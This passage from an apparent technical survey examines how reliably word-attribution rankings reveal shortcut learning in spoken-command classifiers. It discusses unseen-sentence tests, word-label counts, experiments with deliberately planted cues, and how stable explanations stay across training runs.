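The new sentences caused many more errors even though the speakers were already in the training data. Unfamiliar words explain little of the increase in the unseen set. With the original test set's overlap with the training data scaled to 100, the unseen set scored 98 for single words and 87 for word pairs. Yet one model version's error rate rose from 1.5% on the original test set to 14% on the unseen set. It reached 27% on the challenge set, where the word-pair overlap was only 70.

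Differences between the models were also harder to see on the original test set. Pre-training improved accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points there, but by about 10 points on both sets of new sentences.

This seriously limits word rankings. Suppose one model has learned that "softer" means "decrease", while another has memorised the sound of each training sentence together with its label. Silencing "softer" lowers the probability of "decrease" in both models, in the second because the recording no longer matches the memorised sentence. "Softer" therefore gets a high score from both models in every recording of the original test set. A new sentence containing "softer" would show the difference. The word should still get a high score from the first model, but the second has no memorised sentence to match and will probably make a mistake or rely on something else.

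The ranking by Pastor and colleagues uses the original test set, so it cannot separate these two cases. Running their model on the sentences that Arora and colleagues held out would not help, because the model was probably trained on them. One would have to retrain it on the new split, or record or synthesise new commands.

### A newer test with word scores

The models Arora and colleagues tested are now old, but a stronger speech encoder had the same weakness. In *Out-of-distribution generalisation in spoken language understanding*, Porjazovski, Moisio and Kurimo (2024) fine-tuned WavLM to predict the scenario of a command, such as "music" or "calendar". They used SLURP, which has 72,395 recordings of 16,520 different sentences. When the test commands asked for actions that were missing from training, the model's F1 score was 52.7 out of 100, compared with 85.6 when training included those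 actions. When the scenarios and actions were familiar but came in new combinations, it scored 61.1, compared with 80.9 on an ordinary split.

Porjazovski and colleagues also looked for the most important word in each recording using integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity to the audio as the input changes from zeros to the real recording. On the ordinary split, the top words were often "a" or "the". On the split with new combinations, the top words in correctly classified recordings tended to be more relevant, such as "calendar" for the calendar scenario and "lights" for smart-home devices, though the email and transport scenarios were exceptions. They suggest that the ordinary split lets a model rely on stop words, while new combinations force it to use meaningful ones.

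That is plausible, but they call their explanation tentative, and there are two other possibilities. They count how often each word comes first, which favours common words. They also compare only correct predictions. A model that has trouble with new combinations may still get easy commands right, such as those containing "calendar". The list would then look more sensible even if the model used words the same way on both splits.

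The type of microphone also made a large difference, which word counts would not have predicted. A model trained only on headset recordings scored 85.4 on other headset recordings and 69.9 on recordings made without a headset.

More recent evaluations test models on more than new sentences. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) fine-tunes on three tasks, including English banking requests, and tests on others, including banking requests in Indian-accented English, French and Korean. In one test, the category names are meaningless strings of characters, so the model has to rely on the category definitions. Word-label counts from the fine-tuning data are of little use for such a test because that data contains neither the Korean words nor the meaningless labels.

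### How simple the dataset is

*Semantic Complexity in End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (McKenna, Choudhary and colleagues, 2020) proposes several ways to measure how difficult a set of commands is from its transcripts alone. One is entropy, which is higher when the words and word sequences are more varied. Another represents each sentence as a point, with similar sentences close together. It joins the points with the shortest possible network of lines and calculates the share of the network's length that connects sentences with different labels. A value near 0 means that similar sentences nearly always have the same label.

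| Dataset | Different words | Different sentences | Average entropy (bits) | Network between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands | 124 | 248 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Picovoice (coffee orders) | 163 | 592 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Snips SmartLights | 445 | 1,639 | 8.7 | 0.6 |

Fluent Speech Commands is the simplest of the three on every measure. To test whether this simplicity affects accuracy, McKenna and colleagues took 1.6 million requests to a commercial voice assistant and repeatedly removed those with the rarest word sequences. Accuracy rose as the data became simpler, for both model designs they tried. They had to remove about 96% of the different sentences to bring the entropy down to that of Fluent Speech Commands. Removing a random 79% of the requests barely changed accuracy in one of the models, so the smaller size of the filtered data does not explain the gain.

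In such a simple dataset, a model can identify a command from its verb, its object or the sound of the whole sentence, and word-label counts cannot show which of these it uses.

### Counts and attributions answer different questions

Word-label counts show what a model could learn from single words, but the model may not use every strong link in the data. Attributions, which show what the model appears to use, can also be high for words that the counts link only weakly to a label.

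Suppose a heating system has four commands: "more heat", "less heat", "more cold" and "less cold". The first and last have the label "increase", and the other two have the label "decrease". Every word occurs equally often with both labels, so every PMI and every z is 0. Yet a model that answers correctly has to use both words in each command, so silencing either one should affect its prediction.

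This pattern, in which two features determine the label only in combination, is called XOR. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses mathematically how a network learns it when a simpler, spurious feature also predicts the label. Training favours the simple feature, and the network no longer learns the combination from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough. If most people who wanted more warmth also said "please", a model might learn "please" first.

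However, a model may not use a link even if its count is strong. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pre-trained models can learn from a minority of examples that break a spurious pattern, but fail when there are too few of these examples. A word with a share of 95% may be harmless if the model learns from the other 5%.

In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) compared counts with attributions for models that decide whether two Chinese questions mean the same thing. They called a word "biased" if it occurred at least three times in the training data and at least 80% of its occurrences were in examples with one label. The word for "handy", for instance, appeared in 35 examples, 33 of which were labelled "same meaning". Of the 58,230 words, 27% were biased.

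Many of those words probably qualified by luck. If the two labels are equally common, a word that occurs five times has a 37.5% chance of appearing with the same label at least four times. "Handy" has a z of 5.2, so its link is less likely to be due to luck.

Du and colleagues then ranked the words in each test example by their LIME scores. Biased words were among the top four much more often than randomly chosen words, about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% on a third, though not all of them contributed much. When a biased word had the highest score, the models usually had a stronger tendency to predict its label, by 26% on average in one comparison but hardly at all in another. The method itself may account for some of this tendency, since a word is unlikely to contribute most to a prediction that goes against its label. Counts are therefore a useful but unreliable guide to what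 a model relies on.

Gardner and colleagues tested the same connection without attribution scores. They gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as its entire input and recorded the probability of each label. The probability of entailment was 14.7% higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 12.5% for contradiction and 7.9% for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2%. They warn that a one-word input is very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the word in a sentence. This is less of a problem for voice commands, where "louder" can be a complete request.

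### Same data, different top words

Models trained on the same data can also rank words differently, even though the word-label counts are identical. *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (Shende, Helin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Tsetlin machines, which are classifiers made of many logical rules about which words are present or absent. The rules vote for or against each label. Shende and colleagues trained these machines on 120,000 news articles in four topics, first with the usual method and then with versions that minimise an explicit measure of error (a loss). They added up the votes to get an importance for each word, with 1 as the maximum, and averaged it over ten training runs.

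| Topic | Word | Usual method | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | nasdaq | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Science and technology | nasa | −0.59 | 1.00 |
| Sports | coach | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Accuracy was 88.9% with the usual method and 89.7% with the cross-entropy loss, so comparing accuracy would barely reveal how different the rankings are. For the business topic, the usual method gave high importance to "najaf" and "mosque" and negative importance to "economy".

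Shende and colleagues conclude that the new training method gives more accurate interpretations. The first ranking may instead misrepresent its model. It would be odd for a classifier that is right 89% of the time to rely most on "nasdaq" to identify a science story, and adding up votes may hide how the rules work together. Deleting "nasdaq" from some articles would help settle this, but the study did not test it. Either way, no one could have predicted the difference by counting words.

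In the same study, the word ranking for grief in a dataset of 28 emotions was sensible, with "die", "mourn" and "RIP" at the top. But the machines trained with explicit losses did not correctly identify any case of grief in the test data.

The training counts are therefore worth printing next to the attribution scores. If "pause" never occurs with "decrease" in the training transcripts, the model cannot have learned the link from their co-occurrence, and similar-sounding words or a few odd recordings become more likely causes. If a word has a high count and a high score for a label, the model probably uses the link, but someone still has to decide whether it should.

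### Sorting genuine links from spurious ones

The most direct method is to ask people. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, showed three crowdworkers a word in several sentences and asked whether it determined the sentiment. Agreement was good (0.72, where 1 is perfect). One person could do this for the 124 words of Fluent Speech Commands in an afternoon, so automatic methods matter mainly for larger vocabularies.

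Wang and Culotta automated the swap test by searching the data for matching sentences. For each sentence with the word, they removed the word and looked for the most similar context around a different word. With labels of 1 and −1, the word's estimated effect is:

effect(w) = average of (label of the sentence with w − label of its closest match)

If the matches usually have the opposite label, the word is probably genuine. Good matches don't always exist, so the researchers used 200 to 300 words that people had labelled to train a small classifier that also considers how close the matches are. Given one spurious and one genuine word, the classifier would pick out the spurious one 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the mistakes involved rare words with few matches.

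Voice commands are well suited to matching because many differ by a single word. A simple program could list all pairs among the 248 sentences that differ this way and check whether their labels also differ.

Wang and colleagues rely on stability across datasets instead. A genuine word such as "great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films. Their method has three steps:

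1. Rank words by their average importance to the model, with a penalty for rare words. They use the model's attention weights as the measure of importance.
2. Run the same model on a second dataset and keep the words that are much less important there.
3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms, and keep it only if the model's accuracy changes enough.

The crowdworkers then judged the top 50 words after each step. The table gives the proportion they considered spurious:

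| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen product reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The first step is essentially a word ranking like the one for voice commands. For film reviews, only one of the top 50 words was spurious, so reading down a ranking can be a slow way to find shortcuts. The second step can make a genuine word look unstable because the word is rare in the second dataset. For example, "delicious" is genuine in restaurant reviews but hardly occurs in film reviews. "Newspaper" would also look unstable if the second set of commands came from a lighting system.

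The synonym test is meant to catch these cases, but it can also flag genuine links. In one review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, which is good evidence of a shortcut because neither word expresses an opinion. But if a model has learned "louder" and a synonym is rare in its training data, swapping them could also change the prediction, even though the link between "louder" and "increase" is genuine.

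In a later method, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) compare a word's nearest neighbours in a language model's internal representations before and after fine-tuning (*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*). In one test, they made every review containing "movie" negative, and the word's nearest neighbours changed from words like "film" and "music" to words like "flawed" and "disappointing". They present the method as a way to avoid human labels and additional datasets. However, their numerical score uses a second model, trained on data without the planted link, to judge whether the neighbours are positive or negative. Someone with only a biased dataset would not have that model.

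### Is every single-word link suspect?

Gardner and colleagues would consider much of this sorting unnecessary. They argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and a positive review. "Amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not decide from that word alone. A dataset that tests understanding should therefore make each word equally common with every label, as in the four heating commands.

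Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this treats very different links as the same. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Some reviewers may also dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a group for whom "amazing" is an insult. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

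Eisenstein also shows that a dataset without single-word correlations would be unusual. In a toy language of sentences like "the pizza wasn't delicious", the verb and the adjective are both uncorrelated with sentiment only if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews contain a negation. Real data is almost never this balanced, so with enough data a correlation test will flag nearly every word. Deciding which of the flagged links are harmful requires knowledge of the task.

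For voice commands, Eisenstein has the better argument. "Cooler" should be strongly linked to "decrease", and removing that correlation would mean filling the dataset with requests like "don't make it cooler". But Gardner and colleagues identify a gap in the testing, because a model that ignores "don't" can still get a perfect score if no command in the dataset contains it.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, take a position between the two by distinguishing a word's *necessity* for a label from its *sufficiency*. Necessity is the probability that replacing the word with another suitable one would change the label. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the word to an example with a different label would produce this label. "Spielberg" is low on both for a positive review. "Not" often has high necessity, because removing it changes the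 meaning, but low sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues call both words spurious, but a good model should ignore only "Spielberg".

The two kinds of word therefore need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, where a change should not affect the prediction, from sensitivity tests, where a small change should reverse it. An invariance test suits the link between "newspaper" and the action "bring". It would be wrong for "up" in "turn up the heat", because replacing "up" with "down" should change the prediction. Testing whether a model relies too heavily on "up" requires commands that contain the word but do not mean "increase".

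Such commands contain other unfamiliar wording, which can also cause errors. Joshi and colleagues tested whether a model assumes that one sentence follows from another just because they share most of their words. On pairs where this assumption is wrong, the model was right 93.6% of the time for pairs from its usual dataset, but only 56.2% of the time for a specially written set with rarer grammar. A fair test of "up" would therefore also include equally unusual commands without the word.

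## Experiments with planted shortcuts

"Newspaper" ranks near the top for "bring", but nobody can tell whether the ranking is right without knowing how much the voice-command model relies on the word. Researchers get around this problem by planting a shortcut. They build training data in which a cue of their choice predicts a label, train a model on it, confirm that the model uses the cue, and then test whether an explanation method reveals it. This gives them a known answer to check the explanation against, which faithfulness scores do not provide because they are computed with the same masking as the explanations they are used to evaluate.

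### Confirming that the model uses the cue

A model may not need a planted cue, even one that predicts the label perfectly. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a set of photos onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. Their network then distinguished empty skies from empty bamboo forests 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. They concluded that an ideal explanation would highlight only the background.

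Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* with a model trained on the same data. The model did well on backgrounds alone, but also on animals alone. An explanation that highlighted a bird's wing could therefore be correct, even though it was a mistake under the answer key.

To fix this, they first weaken the original cues. In a task with two labels, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the new cue to match the changed labels. On average, a model that ignores the new cue can't be right more often than the larger of r and 1 − r. If r is 0.5, the labels are random, so a model with 97% accuracy must be using the cue. But the model then has nothing else to learn, which is not the case with most real shortcuts.

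Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the original text data and added 20% more examples, in which made-up tokens alone set the label. On new examples of this kind, models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right, and models trained only on the original data got 50%. The first result shows that the models had learned the tokens, and the second shows that nothing else in those examples would have helped them predict the label.

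A third check works on any trained model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, take inputs that the model does not assign to the label in question, add the cue, and count how many switch to that label:

spurious score = (inputs that switch to the label when the cue is added) / (inputs tested)

They treat a model as relying on the cue if it scores above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every cue and label.

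An experiment with planted shortcuts needs to check that the model relies on them, because a model can ignore even a strong pattern in the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied naturally occurring patterns in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", the odds that the label was "contradiction" were ten times as high. Yet the paper's tests found that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern, and that RoBERTa also ignored three others that BERT used. If explanations had been scored only against patterns in the data, correct ones would have been marked wrong for leaving out patterns the model ignored.

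### Laughter, wind and clocks

The experiment closest to a dataset-wide word ranking uses everyday sounds. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) took five target sounds from AudioSet, a collection of labelled audio clips, and paired each with a sound that often accompanies it. For each pair, they built a clean and a spurious dataset, both with 500 clips per class. In the spurious dataset for applause, every applause clip also contains laughter and no other clip does. The clean dataset contains no laughter. They trained a separate model on each of the ten datasets.

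To find out which shortcuts the models had learned, they tested each model on clips with and without the accompanying sound:

| Target and accompanying sound | Spurious training: sound present | Spurious training: sound absent | Clean training: sound present | Clean training: sound absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
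| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

Each number is the average of the share of target clips the model recognised and the share of other clips it correctly labelled as something else. For the models with spurious training, the drop from the first column to the second is statistically significant for every pair except dogs and clocks. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the models learned four of the five shortcuts.

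The drop on target clips is twice the reported drop, because the score averages target and non-target clips, and the non-target clips are the same in both tests. Without female speech, the share of liquid clips that the model recognised fell by about 54 percentage points.

The evidence for the wind shortcut is weaker than for the liquids shortcut. The clips with and without wind are different recordings, and the model trained on clean data also scored 0.083 higher on the windy ones. Nearly half of the 0.176 drop may come from the windy clips being easier, but this is uncertain because each number has a margin of error of about 0.07. For liquids, the model trained on clean data scored the same on both sets, so there is little doubt about that shortcut.

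To reveal the shortcuts, the researchers turned explanations of single clips into a short list of concepts for each class:

1. They divide each clip into segments of 100 milliseconds, mask random groups of segments, and record the model's output. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learns to predict this output from which segments are masked. The segments it finds most useful get the highest importance.
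2. They keep roughly the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest. Six audio-language models then describe what is left.
3. A text-only language model reads one audio model's descriptions of 30 clips per class and picks five concepts that recur in that class and not in the others. It does this separately for each of the six.
4. They keep a concept if it comes up for at least three of the six audio models.

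These concepts survived for the target classes, with the number of audio models that agreed:

| Target and accompanying sound | Clean training | Spurious training |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | beep (4), applause (3), crowd noise (3), explosion (3) | **laughter (5)**, applause (4) |
| Dog, clock | dog barking (6), animal sounds (3) | dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |
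| Bird, wind | bird chirping (6) | bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Car, male speech | car engine (4), vehicle horn (3) | **male speech (5)**, car engine (4) |
| Liquid, female speech | water flowing (5) | **speaking (4)**, water splashing (3) |

The method clearly exposed three of the four shortcuts, and none of the three appears in the column for clean training. It correctly left out the clock, which the model had not learned to use. For wind, it produced only "continuous sound". Bolaños and colleagues argue that a person could identify the sound by listening to the clips, which is fair, but they still score this case as a failure. One of the audio models, Audio Flamingo Next, named the wind, but the voting rule removed it.

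They also report no false alarms, but their scoring makes false alarms hard to detect, because a model with clean training passes if the target sound is on its list, whatever else is there. On the list for applause, "beep" had more support than "applause" itself, probably because the masking cut music off abruptly (15 of the 30 clips had music labels). The list also included "crowd noise" and "explosion", which is a misdescription of clapping. The researchers suggest that the method can find unplanned shortcuts in this way, and "crowd noise" may be one, since 21 of the 30 clips had crowd labels. Someone who didn't know the answer would still have to investigate all three.

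It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed. In the spurious data, laughter occurs in every applause clip and in no other class, so descriptions of the whole clips might have revealed it too. The missing clock is some evidence that the explanations matter, but the ticking may be too quiet to appear in the descriptions. Running steps 2 to 4 on unmasked clips would show how much the explanations add.

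The results apply only partly to spoken words. The audio models output "speaking" but not the words spoken, so a method for voice commands would need a transcript. Using one would remove the caption errors but add errors in aligning word segments with the audio. Thirty clips per class is also a small sample for describing a model's general behaviour.

### A cough and the word "little"

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in speech itself by adding coughs at random points to only the "happy" recordings in IEMOCAP. They measured the chance that a model gives a happy recording a higher "happy" score than a recording with another emotion. This chance was 0.761 for a model trained on the original speech and 0.943 for one trained with the coughs, so the second model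 was using them. In explanations made with the random forest, segments with a cough had higher importance than other segments 92% of the time.

In the same paper's test with a real word, the researchers trained a detector for the spoken word "little" on features from wav2vec 2.0, the speech encoder in the voice-command model. The detector was 82% accurate. In 50 recordings where it was right, every explanation method they tried located the word almost perfectly.

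Masking can therefore find a single spoken word that a speech model relies on. But this was an easy case, because "little" was the only word that mattered. In a command with a shortcut, the model can rely on both the suspicious word and words that genuinely indicate the label. The experiment also did not combine the scores from individual recordings into a ranking.

### Articles, tokens and actors' names in text

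Research on planted words is more advanced for text than for speech. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then replaced every "a", "an" and "the" with "the" in the positive reviews and "a" in the negative ones. Their model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles.

They then examined the model's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes when the network combines them. People often read these weights as explanations. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention. In a ranking by average attention, an article would score only about 9% above the average word, so articles would not stand out even though they were the one thing the model relied on.

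Leave-one-out would probably miss this cue too, because removing one article leaves all the others. Rationale models, which select some of the words and then classify the review from those words alone, did much better. In most settings, they selected almost as many articles as possible.

Bastings and colleagues compared explanation methods on film reviews and on Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They planted three kinds of cue and tested two kinds of network, BERT and the older LSTM. The table shows how many of the top-scoring tokens were planted, as a range over three datasets. The gradient method scores a token by how much a tiny change to its internal representation would change the output.

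| Planted cue | LIME, BERT | LIME, LSTM | Gradient, BERT | Gradient, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Two tokens that count only together | 0.59–0.88 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Two tokens whose order sets the label | 0.71–0.78 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.56 |

With 3,000 masked copies per example, LIME found single tokens almost every time, which is encouraging for word rankings, but it was much less reliable with pairs. With only 100 copies, its score for single tokens in the toxicity data fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on BERT. The gradient method was the best method for BERT but a poor one for LSTM, so a method that passes the test on one kind of model may fail on another.

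These were also the strongest possible shortcuts, because the token set the label regardless of the rest of the text. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted weaker ones. They put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 on 24,862 reviews. With names in 0.3% of the reviews, swapping in the "negative" actor's name cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. With names in 1%, the model misclassified every review that named the actor linked to the opposite label. Even with names in only 0.1%, and a fifth of those examples contradicting the pattern, accuracy on such reviews fell by 4%.

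A rare word can thus badly harm a model, yet a word ranking can miss it. A word in 0.1% of recordings would occur about four times in the test set of Fluent Speech Commands, and the published ranking only includes words that occur at least five times.

Eshuijs and colleagues then scored the planted name in 1,000 reviews and compared its scores with those of a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two names about as well as the team's own method, which uses the model's attention heads, and integrated gradients did worse. However, the researchers already knew which name to check.

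### Known and unknown cues

Confirming a suspected cue is much easier than discovering one. Adebayo and colleagues examined this difference in a 2022 study by planting three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photos of dogs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They then scored how closely each heat map matched an ideal one that highlights only the cue, with 1 meaning identical.

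Four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag in the hand X-rays when the model relied on it, and between 0.46 and 0.61 when the model ignored it. For the dog photos, the two ranges were nearly the same, 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81, so a highlighted tag was almost no help in telling whether the model used it. The methods were poor at showing the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

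The researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). They warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings for a model that relied on a planted cue:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
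| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but only the group that was warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the model. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on concepts named in advance, and the cue was one of those concepts. The 2020 study had a similar result with 54 people. Most noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended the model.

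A word ranking falls between the two situations. It lists every word it scores, so a reader doesn't need to suspect a particular word in advance and is less likely to overlook "please" than a small tag in an X-ray. But the reader will catch a spurious word only if it ranks high enough to be read and seems odd. "Newspaper" reached the top 15 for voice commands, but its link to "bring" looked sensible.

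Words that are genuinely related to a label can also outrank the spurious ones. Ravuru and Srivastava studied a dataset of toxic comments in which mentions of groups such as religions mislead classifiers. The ten single words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none referred to any of the eight groups that the dataset tracks. Their own method, which has a language model propose patterns and then tests each one, found six of the eight. PMI is calculated from word counts, not attribution scores, but a ranking of attribution scores could have the same problem.

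Some cues, such as silence, can't appear in a word ranking. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an experiment in which classifiers identified Alzheimer's disease in a speech dataset with almost 100% accuracy from the silent parts of the recordings. A cue can also be missing from the recordings chosen for explanation. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures, then misclassified a sheep in a picture without the patch. The heat map for that picture highlighted the sheep because the patch wasn't there.

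Once a shortcut is suspected, intervening on it gives more convincing evidence than explaining the model's predictions. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) tests detectors of fake speech this way. It lists possible artefacts, such as those in the non-speech parts of a recording, alters each one in the test data and measures how much worse the detector performs.

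If the vocabulary is small, one could test every word. Adding each of the 124 words in Fluent Speech Commands to 100 commands would take 12,400 runs of the model, about half as many as leave-one-out needs for the test set. This would give a spurious score for every word and action without relying on a ranking. Someone would still have to separate the genuine links from the spurious ones, and the added words would have to sound natural.

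### A planted-word test for voice commands

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training a model that is certain to use a known cue and checking whether the method finds that cue. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for word rankings of an SLU model. The cough experiment is the closest in speech, but its planted cue was a sound and its explanations each covered a single recording.

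The test could link "please" to the action label "decrease" in Fluent Speech Commands. The word fits at the end of almost any command and doesn't indicate the action. Any commands that already contain it should be removed from the data first.

Adding a word to a recording leaves traces, such as a faint click or a longer duration, and the model might learn those instead of the word. Every training recording should therefore get an addition of similar length: "please", the control word "now", or background noise. "Now" should appear equally often with every action.

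The experiments should test links of several strengths. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) similarly inserts a token into text and makes it match the label in an adjustable share of examples. Here, "please" could occur in 1% of the training recordings, or about 231, with "decrease" as the correct action in 100%, 90% or 80% of them. In a further version, "please" would be no more common with "decrease" than with other actions, so there would be no shortcut to find.

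A model may ignore "please" in all of these versions, because the other words in a command already determine the action. Another version should therefore have "please" determine the label regardless of the other words, so that "turn up the heat, please" is labeled "decrease". Such labels are unrealistic, but they make the model learn the cue, as in the experiments by Bastings and colleagues.

To confirm the shortcut, one would add "please" to test commands that the model does not label "decrease" and count how many switch to that label. One could use the thresholds of 0.85 and 0.1 from the X-ray study and report models in between separately. Adding "now" to the same commands would show how many switch because the recording has an extra word.

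The criteria for success should be fixed before anyone computes the ranking:

- *Detection:* the model relies on "please", and the word is among the top 15 for "decrease".
- *Miss:* the model relies on "please", and the word is not among the top 15.
- *False alarm:* "please" is among the top 15 for "decrease" although the model ignores it, or "now" is among the top 15 for any action although adding it changes nothing.

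Zhou and colleagues note in *EXSUM* that saying a model relies on a spurious cue is a general claim, so a high score in one recording would not count as detection.

The choice of test recordings could decide the result. Suppose that a model has learned the shortcut and gives these probabilities for "decrease":

| Command | All words audible | "Please" silenced | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
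| Turn down the heat, please | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Turn up the heat, please | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

In the first command, "down" is enough, so "please" gets almost no credit. If the test set resembles the training data, nearly all the recordings with "please" are like this, and the ranking will miss a shortcut that is obvious from the second command. The test should therefore produce one ranking from ordinary recordings and another from recordings in which "please" conflicts with the rest of the command. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut would have only the ordinary recordings. Leave-one-out would probably reveal the shortcut only in the second ranking. LIME might do better on the ordinary recordings because it sometimes silences "down" as well as "please".

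Estimating how often false alarms occur requires more than one model. If five models without the shortcut produce none, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If 20 models produce none, the limit falls to 14%. These models should use different planted words and actions, in case "please" is unusually easy or hard to find.

These experiments test whether the ranking contains the planted word, but a person still has to notice it. A second stage could give the rankings to people who don't know what was planted and ask them to name any suspicious words. Another group would do the same using only the word-label counts from the training data. Some of the planted words should seem plausible for their labels. Most people would question "please" under "decrease", but they might accept "bedroom", assuming that people like their bedrooms cool and quiet.

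## Repeated measurement: whether the rankings stay the same

When nobody has planted a shortcut, there is no known answer to compare a ranking with. Researchers can still check its reliability, which is how similar the ranking stays when they repeat the measurement under similar conditions. A reliable ranking can be wrong, for example if the aligner always marks the start of "the" too early. But if the top words change whenever someone retrains the model, changes the scoring method or records other speakers, the ranking reflects those choices as much as the model.

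### Nine training runs of one speech model

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 nine times on each of three tasks, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in training. One task was intent classification on Fluent Speech Commands, with separate predictions for action, object and location. The other two were speaker identification and gender classification, both on 12,040 recordings of 40 people from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences.

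The study compared four attribution methods. LIME and feature ablation (also called leave-one-out) mask parts of the recording. The other two are the gradient method and integrated gradients. The study applied each method to three forms of input: the waveform, a spectrogram (the strength of each frequency over time) and the output of the model's first layers.

For each recording, they took the 20% of positions with the highest scores in each run and measured the overlap between two runs:

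agreement = average over recordings of (top positions shared by both runs) / (top positions in one run)

If two runs each have 20 positions in their top 20% and share 12 of them, their agreement is 0.6. Random scores would give about 0.2. Nine runs make 36 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each run is in eight of them.

Agreement was mostly low. With the most detailed scores, nearly every combination of task, method and input had a median below 0.6. Integrated gradients had the highest agreement, but it was still below 0.5 for most tasks. The exception was gender, with a median of about 0.7 and a wide spread between pairs. LIME was usually barely above the level for shuffled scores, probably because it had to score pieces of only 10 milliseconds, and a two-second command has 200 of them.

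Averaging the detailed scores within each word didn't help, and agreement on the intent slots never passed 0.6. Silencing whole words gave acceptable agreement for action and object and somewhat less for location, but no method was consistently reliable for speaker or gender. According to the researchers, this is because a few words decide the intent, which leaves little room for disagreement, while cues to a person's identity are spread across the whole recording.

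This is encouraging for word rankings, though the test is fairly easy to pass for short commands. The top 20% of a five-word command is a single word, so agreement is roughly how often two runs have the same top word. The order of the other four words doesn't affect it.

Location may have done worse because several words in a command can indicate it, as Shen and colleagues suggest. It may also have done worse because no particular word indicates the location "none". *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* supports the second reason. It fine-tuned 200 text classifiers on each dataset and compared explanations from 100 equally accurate ones. When the name "John" or "James" determined the label, the explanations were almost identical across models. When only the absence of "John" marked a class, each model's explanation had a correlation of about 0.7 with the average of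 the others.

### Do equally accurate runs use the same words?

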